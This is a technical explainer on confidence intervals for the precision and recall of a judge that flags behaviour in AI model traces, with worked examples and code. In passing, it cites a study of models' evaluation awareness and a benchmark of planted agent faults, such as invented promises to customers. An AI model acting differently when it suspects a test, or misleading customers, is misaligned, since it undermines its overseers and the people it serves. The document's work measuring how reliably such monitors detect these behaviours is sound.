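| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

These averages weight every proportion from 0 to 1 equally, but a useful judge probably has high precision and a low omission rate. Agresti and Coull also averaged over proportions concentrated around 0.10, which by symmetry covers precisions around 0.90, and found similar results.

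Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so they also measured the share of true proportions from 0 to 1 for which coverage was between 93% and 97%. This share was 96.8% for Wilson and 83.0% for Clopper–Pearson at n = 100, and 79.2% and 29.7% at n = 20.

Brown and colleagues found that Wald and Wilson intervals are almost equally wide on average, and Jeffreys intervals are very slightly narrower. Agresti–Coull intervals are two to four percentage points wider than Jeffreys intervals in samples of up to about 20, but the gap fades in samples larger than 30. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) reached similar conclusions by mathematical approximation in a follow-up paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*. They found that the coverage of Wilson and Jeffreys intervals fluctuates around the stated level, and that both are shorter than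 the Wald interval except when p is near 0 or 1.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson or Jeffreys, "depending on taste". For larger samples, they find Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull comparable and recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to present, which matters little to someone with a computer. In a comment printed with the paper, Agresti and Coull prefer Wilson for statistical practice and keep their own interval for elementary teaching.

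No method removes the jumps in coverage entirely. A sample of 100 has only 101 possible counts, and therefore 101 possible intervals, so coverage changes abruptly whenever the true value crosses the limit of one of them. At a true precision of 90%, coverage with 100 labels is 93.2% for Wald, 93.6% for Wilson and 95.6% for Jeffreys. At 89.3%, coverage is 91.1% for Wald and 94.9% for Wilson. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are better because their coverage stays close to 95% over most of the range.

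### Dips near 0 and 1

Wilson and Jeffreys intervals both have narrow regions near 0 and 1 where coverage falls well below 95%. For Wilson at n = 100, Agresti and Coull found a minimum of 83.8%, at proportions of 0.002 and 0.998. A larger sample moves the dip closer to 0 and 1, to a distance of about 0.18/n, but does not remove it.

The omission rate can fall into this region. Suppose the cleared stratum of 9,500 traces contained only eight misses, an omission rate of 0.084%. A sample of 200 would contain no misses about 84% of the time, and the Wilson interval would then include the true rate. If the sample contained one miss, the interval would start at 0.088% and exclude the true rate, so coverage would be about 84%. If the stratum contained nine misses, the true rate would be 0.095%, the interval from a sample with one miss would include it, and coverage would be over 98%.

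The dip in coverage for Jeffreys lies a little further from the edge, where it can affect intervals for precision. If all 100 labelled flagged traces show the behaviour, the Jeffreys interval starts at 97.5%. For a judge whose true precision is just below 97.5%, about 8% of samples contain no false alarms, and the interval misses the true value in all of them. It also misses in samples with unusually many false alarms, so coverage falls to about 88%.

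Brown and colleagues adjust both intervals for counts near 0 and n. For Jeffreys, they take the limit at a count of 0 or n from the Clopper–Pearson interval, and extend the interval to 0 at a count of 1 and to 1 at a count of n − 1. They admit that this fix has no deeper justification. For Wilson, they replace the lower limit at counts of 1 and 2 (and 3 if n is above 50) with smaller values based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The new lower limit at a count of 1 is 0.051/n. They change the upper limits for counts near n in the same way. Neither fix changes the interval for 90 out of 100.

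### Clopper–Pearson and the case for a guarantee

The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every value of p. It uses exact binomial probabilities, which give the chance of each count when every draw has the same probability p of success, instead of a normal approximation. The lower limit is the value of p at which a count of r or more has probability 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which a count of r or fewer has probability 2.5%. For 90 correct flags out of 100, the limits are 82.4% and 95.1%. If true precision were 82.4%, only 2.5% of samples of 100 flags would contain 90 or more correct ones, and if it were 95.1%, only 2.5% would contain 90 or fewer.

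The limits are also points of beta distributions:

- Lower limit = the 2.5% point of Beta(r, n − r + 1), or 0 if r = 0.
- Upper limit = the 97.5% point of Beta(r + 1, n − r), or 1 if r = n.

The Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys limits are both quantiles of beta distributions, with parameters that differ by one half, and the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues connect the two through the mid-P interval, a compromise. Clopper–Pearson counts the full probability of the observed result in each tail, which makes it too conservative. The mid-P interval counts half of that probability, and its limits are approximately those of Jeffreys.

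*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval's guarantee makes it wider than the best approximate intervals by about 1/n on average, or one percentage point with 100 labels. To get an interval 12 points wide at a precision of 90%, Clopper–Pearson needs 113 labels by Thulin's formula, whereas an approximate interval needs about 96. At three minutes each, the extra 17 labels take 51 minutes.

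Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", but several statisticians objected in comments printed with their paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that when coverage of exactly 95% is impossible, too much is better than too little. They also pointed to exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper–Pearson, such as the Blyth–Still–Casella interval. At n = 25, the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 points shorter than these on average.

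Brown and colleagues replied that exact intervals could still be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, which they did not consider negligible. They also argued that most statistical models are approximate, so a stated 95% should mean about 95% coverage. Thulin notes that this argument is weaker for proportions, because the binomial model often accurately describes how the data arose. He prefers Clopper–Pearson to the shorter exact intervals because those intervals have awkward properties. For example, a 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval does not always lie inside the 95% one.

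A Wilson or Jeffreys interval is better for a research paper that describes how well a judge works, because the reader wants a realistic range and errors in the hand labels can easily matter more than a percentage point of width. Clopper–Pearson makes more sense if a decision depends on the limit, for instance if a company may use a judge only when the lower limit on its precision is above 80%. People who rely on such a rule care about the interval's error rate for their particular judge, which good average coverage over all possible judges does not guarantee. Thulin mentions that some regulators require exact intervals.

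### One-sided limits

A method can have good two-sided coverage and still miss the true value more often on one side than the other. With 100 labels and a true precision of 90%, the Wilson interval lies entirely above the true value in 2.4% of samples and entirely below it in 4.0%. For Jeffreys the figures are 2.4% and 2.1%. Wilson's misses are uneven because its formula moves the centre of the interval from the observed proportion towards 50%.

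Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found that the one-sided lower Wilson limit has too little coverage when p is small and too much when p is large. By symmetry, the reverse is true of the upper limit.

A typical judge has high precision and a low omission rate, so the Wilson lower limit on precision and upper limit on the omission rate tend to be slightly too pessimistic. The Wilson upper limit on precision and lower limit on the omission rate tend to hold less often than their stated confidence level. The effect is small in the example, where the one-sided 95% lower limit on precision is 84.0% by Wilson and 84.2% by Jeffreys.

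Webber cites Liu and Kott for the statement that Jeffreys avoids this bias. Their results support it for proportions between 0.2 and 0.8, where they count Jeffreys among the good methods at n = 30, but they find large drops in its coverage near 0 and 1. For proportions below 0.2 or above 0.8, they prefer the mid-P interval and two intervals that correct explicitly for the binomial's skewness. Jeffreys is thus a reasonable choice for a one-sided limit on a precision of 70%, but the mid-P or Clopper–Pearson limit is safer for an omission rate near zero.

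### When the labels cover a large share of the stratum

All the formulas so far assume that the stratum is much larger than the sample. In the running example, the labellers read 100 of the 500 flagged traces, a fifth of the stratum, so only the other 400 are uncertain. They found 10 false alarms, so precision across the 500 cannot be above 98%.

If the labellers read all 500 flagged traces and find 450 real cases, precision is exactly 90%, with no sampling error. The Wilson formula would still give an interval from 87.1% to 92.3%.

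The exact model for drawing without replacement is the hypergeometric distribution. If the flagged stratum contains R1 real cases, the probability that a sample of n1 traces contains k of them is

C(R1, k) × C(N1 − R1, n1 − k) / C(N1, n1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An analyst can test each possible value of R1 with this formula and keep those that are compatible with the sample. The Bayesian counterpart is the beta-binomial distribution, which Webber uses with both parameters of the prior set to 1/2, as in the Jeffreys prior. It gives a distribution for the number of real cases among the unlabelled traces, to which the analyst adds the cases already found.

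A simpler correction is often enough. Drawing without replacement multiplies the variance of p̂ by about 1 − n/N, and the standard error by the square root of that. In the flagged stratum 1 − n/N is 0.8, so the standard error falls by 11%. Multiplying z² by 0.8 throughout the Wilson formula gives an interval from 83.5% to 94.1%, compared with 82.6% to 94.5% without the correction. In the cleared stratum the labellers read only 200 of 9,500 traces, so the standard error falls by about 1%, which is small enough to ignore.

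The correction applies only to precision on this set of traces. If the 500 flagged traces are a sample of what the judge will flag in future, labelling all of them still leaves uncertainty about its future precision, so the ordinary Wilson or Jeffreys interval is the right one.

Traces that come in groups cause the opposite problem. The binomial formulas assume independent draws, but traces from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models reason in strategic games, reports Wilson intervals because many of its proportions are close to 0 or 1. Its repeated trials share prompts and games, so it also calculates intervals by resampling whole groups of trials. For individual models, the resampled intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals. Labellers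 can avoid this problem when estimating precision on the flagged stratum by drawing single traces from it at random. If they draw 20 prompts and read all the flagged traces from each, a Wilson interval based on the number of traces will probably be too narrow.

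## How is an interval for recall built from two samples?

In the running example, the weighted estimate of recall is 82.6%, and a good 95% interval runs from about 60% to 96%. That is three times as wide as the interval for precision, even though the labellers read twice as many cleared traces as flagged ones. The recall interval is so wide almost entirely because they found only two misses.

### Why recall is not a simple proportion here

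The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals apply to a count of successes in n independent draws that all have the same chance of success. The labelled cases do not meet this condition for recall, because the labellers sampled flagged cases at a much higher rate than missed ones. Of the 92 labelled cases, 90 were flagged, which gives a Wilson interval of 92.4% to 99.4%. This interval excludes the weighted estimate of 82.6%.

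A Wilson interval based on the weighted estimate is still too narrow. For a proportion of 82.6% in a sample of 92, the interval is 73.6% to 89.0%. This would be reasonable if the labellers had drawn all cases at the same rate and found 76 flagged cases and 16 misses, but they found only two misses, so the estimate is much less certain.

### When a plain Wilson interval is valid

A Wilson interval for recall is valid if the cases the judge found and the cases it missed had the same chance of entering the sample. A simple random sample of all the traces meets this condition. In the example, a random sample of 300 traces would contain about 16 cases. If the judge flagged 13 of them, the Wilson interval would be 57.0% to 93.4%, about as wide as the intervals from two separate samples.

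In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model fails, using a few outputs with both human and judge labels and many with judge labels only. They assume that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample, so they can treat the judge's recall as an ordinary proportion. With a uniform prior, the posterior for recall is Beta(1 + failures caught, 1 + failures missed). They take a 75% interval from this posterior and consider only recall values inside it when estimating the failure rate.

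The condition also holds if every item has a label. Gulati and Wunder scored models' answers to mathematics problems by how likely they were to be correct, and counted how many of the wrong answers were among the 5% with the lowest scores. Every answer they analysed had a reference solution, so they could use Wilson intervals for recall. For one model, their figures imply 80 wrong answers, of which a classifier trained on the model's internal activations flagged 39. The Wilson interval for 39 out of 80 is 38.1% to 59.5%. The binomial model is only approximate here, because the number of flagged answers is fixed and each wrong answer flagged leaves one fewer place for the others.

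In the third situation, the faults are planted. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always follows the refund procedure, then introduced one fault at a time into copies of its runs. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. One judge, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, flagged 17 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. Mohammadi resampled the runs to get an interval of 22% to 48% for the judge's recall on this type of fault. The Wilson interval is the same to the nearest percentage point.

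The two methods give different intervals when the six types of fault are pooled. A second judge, which saw every step and was instructed to check each one, caught 257 of the 300 faults, or 85.7%. The Wilson interval is 81.3% to 89.2%, while Mohammadi's is 84% to 88%. Mohammadi's is narrower because Mohammadi resampled within each type, which kept the mix of types fixed. The judge also caught all 50 faults in each of four types, so resampling those types always gives 50 successes and adds nothing to the interval's width.

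A Wilson interval also requires independent cases, and planted cases often share their wording. For one type of fault, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The second judge caught one of these promises in all eight cases where it appeared, and the other three in one of 42 cases. Recall for this type was 18%, with an interval of 8% to 30%, but that recall depends mostly on which four promises the researcher wrote. Mohammadi notes that the interval understates this uncertainty.

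Even with a valid interval, recall on planted cases can overstate how well a judge detects faults. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the request and reply could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean runs from its recall, which gives zero for these faults.

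### The delta method

If the labellers sampled the two strata at different rates, the interval has to combine two separate uncertainties. Webber's form of the estimator makes this easier:

recall = 1 / (1 + R0/R1)

Recall depends only on the ratio of the two independent estimates, so their relative errors matter. In the example, the estimate of R1 is 450 with a standard error of 13 (3%), and the estimate of R0 is 95 with a standard error of 66 (70%).

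The delta method, which Webber calls propagation of error, turns these into a standard error for recall. It treats recall as a straight-line function of R1 and R0 near their estimates. The slope for each variable says how much recall changes when that variable rises by one trace:

- Slope for R1 = R0 / (R1 + R0)² = 95 / 545² = 0.00032
- Slope for R0 = −R1 / (R1 + R0)² = −450 / 545² = −0.00152

Multiplying each variance by the square of its slope and adding the results gives the variance of recall:

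Var(recall) ≈ [R0² × Var(R1) + R1² × Var(R0)] / (R1 + R0)⁴

The variances of the two counts are those of a sample proportion, scaled up to the stratum and corrected for drawing without replacement:

- Var(R1) = N1² × p̂1(1 − p̂1)/n1 × (1 − n1/N1) = 500² × 0.9 × 0.1/100 × 0.8 = 180
- Var(R0) = N0² × p̂0(1 − p̂0)/n0 × (1 − n0/N0) = 9,500² × 0.01 × 0.99/200 × 0.979 ≈ 4,373

Here p̂1 is r1/n1 and p̂0 is r0/n0. The variance of recall is 0.01006, and the standard error is 0.100. The cleared stratum contributes 99.8% of the variance, so the standard error would hardly have changed if people had labelled all 500 flagged traces.

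The 95% interval is 82.6% ± 1.96 × 10.0 points, or 62.9% to 102.2%. The upper limit is impossible because recall cannot exceed 100%. The method produces it by assuming that the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount, even though recall has much more room below 82.6% than above it.

Like the Wald interval, this one has zero width if the sample contains no misses. If true recall is 82.6%, that happens in about 13% of samples. Another 2% contain six or more misses and give an interval that lies entirely below the true recall, so coverage is only about 85%.

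Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale keeps the upper limit below 100%. The log-odds of recall are ln(R1/R0) = ln(450/95) = 1.56, and their standard error is 0.100 / (0.826 × 0.174) = 0.70. Converting the limits back to proportions gives 54.7% to 94.9%. Webber suggests testing this method in future work, but points out that it still gives a zero-width interval when the estimate is 100%.

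### Converting limits on the omission rate

Because the cleared stratum contributes almost all the uncertainty, a simple method is to find an interval for the omission rate and convert its limits to recall. With R1 held at its estimate of 450, the conversion is

recall = 1 / (1 + 9,500 × omission rate / 450)

Recall falls as the omission rate rises, so the upper limit on the omission rate gives the lower limit on recall. For two misses in 200 labelled traces, the results are:

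| Interval for the omission rate | Omission rate | Misses in the cleared stratum | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.27% to 3.57% | 26 to 339 | 57.0% to 94.5% |
| Jeffreys | 0.21% to 3.17% | 20 to 301 | 59.9% to 95.8% |

Both intervals extend about twice as far below the estimate as above it. The Wilson interval is lower because its formula moves the omission rate further towards one half. A difference of 0.4 percentage points in the upper limit on the omission rate amounts to 38 of 9,500 traces, which is enough to move the lower limit on recall by three points.

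### Adding the uncertainty in precision

These intervals treat R1 as known. The simplest way to allow for its uncertainty is to combine the least favourable limits. The 95% Wilson interval for precision is 82.6% to 94.5%, which puts R1 between 413 and 472. Recall is lowest if R1 is 413 and R0 is 339, and highest if R1 is 472 and R0 is 26:

- Lower limit = 413 / (413 + 339) = 54.9%
- Upper limit = 472 / (472 + 26) = 94.8%

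With Jeffreys limits, the same calculation gives about 58% to 96%.

Combining two independent 95% intervals guarantees only about 90% confidence in the interval for recall. Both intervals contain their true values about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and whenever they do, the combined interval contains the true recall. Actual coverage is usually higher, because the combined interval can still contain the true recall when one of the other two misses its true value.

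An analyst who wants at least 95% confidence can start from two 97.5% intervals, which in the example gives 50.6% to 95.5%. These guarantees are strict if the original intervals are Clopper–Pearson, but only approximate if they are Wilson or Jeffreys.

The first calculation is enough for someone who needs only a lower limit on recall. Its figure of 54.9% depends on the lower limit for precision and the upper limit for the omission rate. Each limit has about a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most about 5%. Therefore, 54.9% is a one-sided lower limit with at least 95% confidence, within the accuracy of the Wilson method.

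Combining the worst limits is pessimistic, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be that far off in directions that shift recall the same way. A less cautious method takes the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, because the variances of independent estimates add. On the log scale, the upper Wilson limit for R0 is ln(339/95) = 1.27 above its estimate, and the lower limit for R1 is ln(450/413) = 0.09 below its estimate. The combined distance is √(1.27² + 0.09²) = 1.28, and the resulting interval for recall is 56.9% to 94.5%. Holding R1 at 450 gave 57.0% to 94.5%, so the uncertainty in precision moves the lower limit by about 0.1 percentage points.

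Holding R1 fixed is less safe if precision is low or the sample contains many misses. The relative error of R0 is roughly 1/√r0, which is 71% for two misses and 10% for 100. If the labellers had found the behaviour in only 20 of the 100 flagged traces, the relative error of R1 would be about 20%, so with 100 misses in the other sample, precision would be the larger source of uncertainty.

### Simulating recall from two posteriors

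A Monte Carlo simulation, which uses repeated random draws, can combine the two uncertainties without these approximations. Webber starts with the Jeffreys posteriors for the two strata: Beta(90.5, 10.5) for precision and Beta(2.5, 198.5) for the omission rate. The steps are:

1. Draw a random value from each posterior, for example a precision of 0.91 and an omission rate of 0.015.
2. Apply these rates to the unlabelled traces and add the cases already found. In this draw, R1 = 90 + 400 × 0.91 = 454 and R0 = 2 + 9,300 × 0.015 = 141.5.
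3. Calculate recall, which here is 454 / 595.5 = 76.2%.
4. Repeat 40,000 times and sort the results. The 1,000th and 39,000th values are the limits of the 95% interval.

This gives an interval of about 60% to 95%. The limits vary slightly from run to run. With 40,000 draws, the lower limit usually changes by a few tenths of a percentage point.

Step 2 leaves out one source of variation. If the omission rate is 1.5%, the 9,300 unlabelled cleared traces need not contain exactly 139.5 misses, any more than 100 tosses of a fair coin must give 50 heads. Webber's preferred method uses the beta-binomial distribution, which adds this variation by drawing a whole number of cases at the chosen rate. In Python, with the NumPy library, the calculation is:

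```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
p1 = rng.beta(90.5, 10.5, 40000)
p0 = rng.beta(2.5, 198.5, 40000)
R1 = 90 + rng.binomial(400, p1)
R0 = 2 + rng.binomial(9300, p0)
recall = R1 / (R1 + R0)
print(np.quantile(recall, [0.025, 0.975]))
```

The interval is now about 60% to 96%. The extra variation makes little difference here because the labellers read only 2% of the cleared stratum, so the rate itself is the main unknown. The extra variation matters more when they read a large share of the stratum.

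The 5th percentile of the same simulated values, about 63%, is a one-sided 95% lower limit for recall. About 14% of the draws fall below 70%, so someone who accepts the priors would give that probability to the judge finding less than 70% of the cases.

The procedure also works when the labellers have divided a stratum into smaller groups. The analyst draws from a separate posterior for each group and adds the counts. A few large groups are safer than many small ones, because the choice of prior matters more when there are many small groups, as Webber warns. Suppose the labellers in the example had split the cleared stratum into ten groups of 950, read 20 traces from each, and found two misses in total. The prior adds half an imaginary miss to each group, or five in total, which is more than the two real ones. The posterior mean for R0 would be 312 instead of 118, and the recall estimate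 would be much lower with the same labels.

### The stratified bootstrap

The bootstrap is a popular alternative because it needs no prior and no formula for the variance. It treats the labelled sample as a stand-in for the whole set and draws new samples from it. In a stratified bootstrap, the analyst resamples each stratum separately, drawing with replacement 100 labels from the 100 flagged traces and 200 from the 200 cleared ones, so some labels appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then calculates weighted recall and repeats the process thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the endpoints of the interval.

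*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. The labels for one of its benchmarks came from a design that suits this method. A panel of five GPT-5 judges assessed 552 pairs of patients and trials, and a clinician checked a stratified subset. An analyst could build an interval for the panel's recall by resampling the clinician's labels within each stratum and weighting them to represent all 552 pairs.

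The bootstrap is too optimistic when the sample contains few misses. In the running example, it gives an interval from about 65% to 100%. The upper limit is 100% because about 13% of the resamples contain neither of the two misses and so give a recall of exactly 100%. But recall cannot be 100%, because the labellers found two misses. The lower limit is about five points higher than the one from the simulation with Beta posteriors.

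If the labellers find no misses in the cleared stratum, every bootstrap resample of it also contains none, so recall is always 100% and the interval has no width. The bootstrap only reuses labels from the sample, so it cannot represent misses that the labellers might have found in a different one. The Beta posterior avoids this because it still gives some probability to omission rates above zero.

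Mohammadi faced the same problem with a rule-based checker that caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types. The checker's results did not vary within any group, so resampling would have given zero-width intervals. Mohammadi omitted bootstrap intervals for the checker's recall and used Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates of exactly 0% or 100%.

The bootstrap is more useful for comparing two judges on the same traces. Gulati and Wunder found that their classifier caught 22.5 percentage points more of one model's errors than the model caught by judging its own answers. Both methods ranked the same answers, so their mistakes were related, and two separate Wilson intervals would not show how uncertain the difference was. Gulati and Wunder resampled the wrong and right answers separately 2,000 times and recalculated the difference each time.

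### Webber's test of nine intervals

Webber compared nine intervals for recall by simulation. For each of three scenarios he created 1,000 artificial collections of documents, drew 1,000 samples from each, and counted how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true recall. The scenarios were:

- **Neutral:** up to 4 million documents, of which 2% to 80% were relevant, with samples of 10 to 4,000 from each segment.
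- **Legal:** 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which 0.3% to 11.5% were relevant, modelled on a competition in searching legal documents. The median sampling rate was 2% for retrieved documents and 0.5% for unretrieved ones.
- **Small:** 1,000 to 10,000 documents, of which 2% to 22% were relevant. Assessors read 20% to 50% of the retrieved documents and 5% to 30% of the others.

The running example resembles the small scenario in size and prevalence, but its 2% sampling rate in the cleared stratum is closer to that of the legal scenario.

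Webber judged the intervals by four criteria. Coverage should average close to 95% and vary little from one collection to another, and intervals that miss the true recall should be too high as often as too low. Among intervals that meet these conditions, narrower ones are better. The table gives average coverage in each scenario, average width in the legal scenario, and the typical distance of coverage from 95% (the root mean squared error, averaged over the three scenarios).

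| Method | Neutral | Legal | Small | Width, legal (points) | Typical error in coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple binomial | 90% | 70% | 93% | 13 | 23.1 |
| Delta method | 94% | 86% | 93% | 23 | 10.7 |
| Delta, one added to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% | 27 | 4.2 |
| Delta, two added to each count | 95% | 83% | 93% | 24 | 9.0 |
| Koopman | 95% | 95% | 97% | 27 | 1.4 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 95% | 95% | 92% | 28 | 2.0 |
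| Beta-binomial, uniform prior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 26 | 1.0 |
| Beta-binomial, most conservative prior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 28 | 1.2 |
| Beta-binomial, both parameters 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 28 | 1.0 |

The simple binomial interval treats recall as an ordinary proportion and uses the Wald formula. Koopman's method gives an approximate interval for the ratio of two binomial proportions, which Webber converted to an interval for recall. The "most conservative" prior lets the data change the analyst's beliefs as much as possible.

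The first four methods do worst in the legal scenario, where samples from the unretrieved segment often contain few or no relevant documents. The delta method's coverage averages 94% in the neutral scenario, but Webber found that it was often far lower in individual collections.

Adding successes and failures to the counts, as Agresti and Coull do, helps less with recall than with a single proportion. In the running example, adding two imaginary misses and two correct clearances would raise the estimate of R0 from 95 to 186. Adjusting the flagged sample in the same way as well would lower the estimate of recall from 82.6% to 70.4%. Webber found that such over-correction caused the low coverage in the legal scenario. Adding one to each count worked better, but still left coverage at 90%.

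In the small scenario, Koopman's intervals were too wide because they ignored the documents already assessed. The Beta intervals with the Jeffreys prior accounted for those documents but were too narrow because they omitted the extra variation in the number of relevant documents among the unassessed documents. The beta-binomial intervals include this variation, and their average coverage was 95% in every scenario.

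The choice between the three beta-binomial priors makes less difference. The uniform prior tended to understate recall because it was sometimes too strong for the unretrieved segment, where relevant documents were rare. The most conservative prior often overstated recall. Webber recommends the Jeffreys prior, which sets both parameters to 0.5, because it best balanced the two kinds of error. The evidence for it is experimental, since the theoretical argument for this prior does not apply to a count of whole documents. He acknowledges that it differs little from the uniform prior, which came closest to 95% coverage in more individual collections than any other method.

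The weaker methods often do well too. In individual collections, the better methods came closer to 95% than the delta method in only a moderate majority of cases. The delta method's average error is large because it fails badly in particular circumstances. An analyst cannot tell from the sample whether the whole set meets those circumstances, so Webber advises using the method that is most accurate overall.

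He then applied the recommended interval to results from the 2008 and 2009 rounds of the legal search competition. It agreed closely with the delta method's interval when the samples contained many missed documents, but generally extended further below the estimate than above it when they contained few or none. For one 2009 team with an estimated recall of 77.8%, the delta method gave an interval of 48.5% to 107.0%, although the assessors already knew that the team had missed several relevant documents. The beta-binomial interval was 45.1% to 92.8%.

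## What does it show if the labellers find no missed case?

In the second version of the running example, the labellers again find the behaviour in 90 of the 100 flagged traces, but in none of the 200 cleared ones. The estimated number of misses is 9,500 × 0/200 = 0, so estimated recall is 450/450, or 100%. The design weights make no difference, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. But the true recall could easily be 80%, and a 95% interval extends down to about 72%. The labellers read only 2% of the cleared stratum, and the rest could contain more than 100 misses.

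### The lower limit on recall

The labellers read a much larger share of the flagged traces than of the cleared ones, so recall can't be estimated from the share of labelled cases that the judge flagged. The judge flagged all 90, and the Wilson interval for 90 out of 90 has a lower limit of 95.9%, which is far too high. That limit would be correct if the labellers had read one in five traces from both strata, including 1,900 cleared traces, and found no misses.

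The correct calculation starts from U, the upper limit on the omission rate. If the omission rate is at most U, the cleared stratum contains at most U × N0 misses, and therefore

recall ≥ R1 / (R1 + U × N0) = 1 / (1 + U × N0/R1)

With no misses in 200 labels, the Clopper–Pearson value of U is 1.83%. There are 9,500 cleared traces and 450 real cases among the flagged ones, so N0/R1 is 21.1, and even a small omission rate can mean a large loss of recall. At an omission rate of 1.83%, there would be about 1.83 × 21.1 = 39 misses for every 100 real cases that the judge flagged, and recall would be 1/1.39, or 72%.

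The ratio is larger for a rarer behaviour. If the judge had flagged only 50 of the 10,000 traces, 45 of them correctly, there would be 221 cleared traces for each correctly flagged one. Finding no missed case in the same 200 labels would then show only that recall is at least 20%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a similar warning. If 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit shows that missed items make up at most 0.5% of the collection, recall could still be as low as 50%.

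In their example, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Labellers check 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences and find none relevant, which shows that at most 853 of the excluded sentences are relevant. They also check 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so the selected set contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Recall is therefore at least 85%. If they had found one relevant sentence among the 300, the upper limit on missed sentences would have been 1,287 and the lower limit on recall would have been 79%. With two, the limits would have been 1,668 and 75%.

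This calculation uses a lower limit for R1, the number of relevant sentences selected, whereas the 72% for the running example was calculated with R1 fixed at its estimate of 450. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit on precision is 82.4%, or 412 relevant sentences, so the lower limit on recall is 412/(412 + 174), or 70.3%. As before, combining the two limits gives at least 95% confidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the permitted 5% chance of error need not be split equally between them. Allowing a 4% chance of error for the omission rate and 1% for precision raises the limit on recall to 72.7%, because the omission rate is the main source of uncertainty. The analyst has to choose the split before seeing the labels.

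If nobody reads any cleared traces, U is 100% and the lower limit on recall is 450/9,950, or 4.5%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can improve on this with labels from the flagged side alone. Those labels would be the same even if every cleared trace showed the behaviour, so a valid method has to allow for that possibility.

### The rule of three and other upper limits

The formulas for U are simple when the labellers find no misses. If the omission rate is p, the chance that a sample of n0 cleared traces contains no misses is (1 − p)^n0. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is the value of p at which this chance is 2.5%:

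U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n0)

A one-sided 95% limit uses 5% instead. Taking logarithms gives n0 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so U is about 3/n0. This approximation is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to medical readers in 1983. For 200 labels it gives 1.5%, compared with an exact value of 1.49%.

The Wilson limit comes from setting p̂ = 0 in the score test. The condition p ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n0) simplifies to

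U = z² / (n0 + z²)

The Jeffreys limit is the 97.5% point of Beta(1/2, n0 + 1/2). The table compares the four methods, with R1 held at 450.

| Method | Approximate U | U for 200 labels | Misses allowed | Recall limit, 50 labels | Recall limit, 200 labels | Recall limit, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 3.8/n0 | 1.88% | 179 | 39.9% | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.7/n0 | 1.83% | 174 | 40.0% | 72.2% | 92.8% |
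| Rule of three (one-sided) | 3.0/n0 | 1.50% | 143 | 44.1% | 75.9% | 94.0% |
| Jeffreys | 2.5/n0 | 1.25% | 118 | 49.3% | 79.2% | 95.0% |

The rule of three gives a higher lower limit on recall than the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval only because it is one-sided. The two-sided equivalent of its 3/n0 is 3.7/n0.

In this example the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on recall is close to n0/(n0 + 78), where 78 is 3.7 × 21.1. With 50 labels and no miss, the judge could therefore still be finding fewer than half of the cases. Even 1,000 labels without a miss do not establish a recall of 95% by any of the four methods, although the Jeffreys limit comes close at 94.97%.

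These formulas treat the labels as independent draws, so they are slightly pessimistic for a sample drawn without replacement. With 200 labels, the exact hypergeometric calculation reduces the upper limit on missed cases from 174 to 171, which raises the lower limit on recall from the Clopper–Pearson value of 72.2% to 72.5%. With 1,000 labels, the lower limit on recall rises from 92.8% to 93.2%.

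The lower limit on recall can be very low in small published checks. In the Qwen study of evaluation awareness, the labeller found no missed cases in 15 cleared traces, so the upper Clopper–Pearson limit on the omission rate is 21.8%. If the labeller chose the 15 at random and the judge had flagged about a tenth of the 3,402 pieces of reasoning, the check shows only that recall was at least about 32%.

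### How often an imperfect judge passes

The same point is easier to see as a probability. Suppose that the flagged stratum contains 450 real cases and the judge's true recall is 80%. The cleared stratum then contains about 112 misses, an omission rate of 1.18%. The chance that 200 cleared traces include none of them is (1 − 0.0118)^200, or about 9%. For other values of recall, the chances are:

| True recall | Misses in the cleared stratum | Chance of no misses in 200 labels |
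|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 193 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 112 | 9% |
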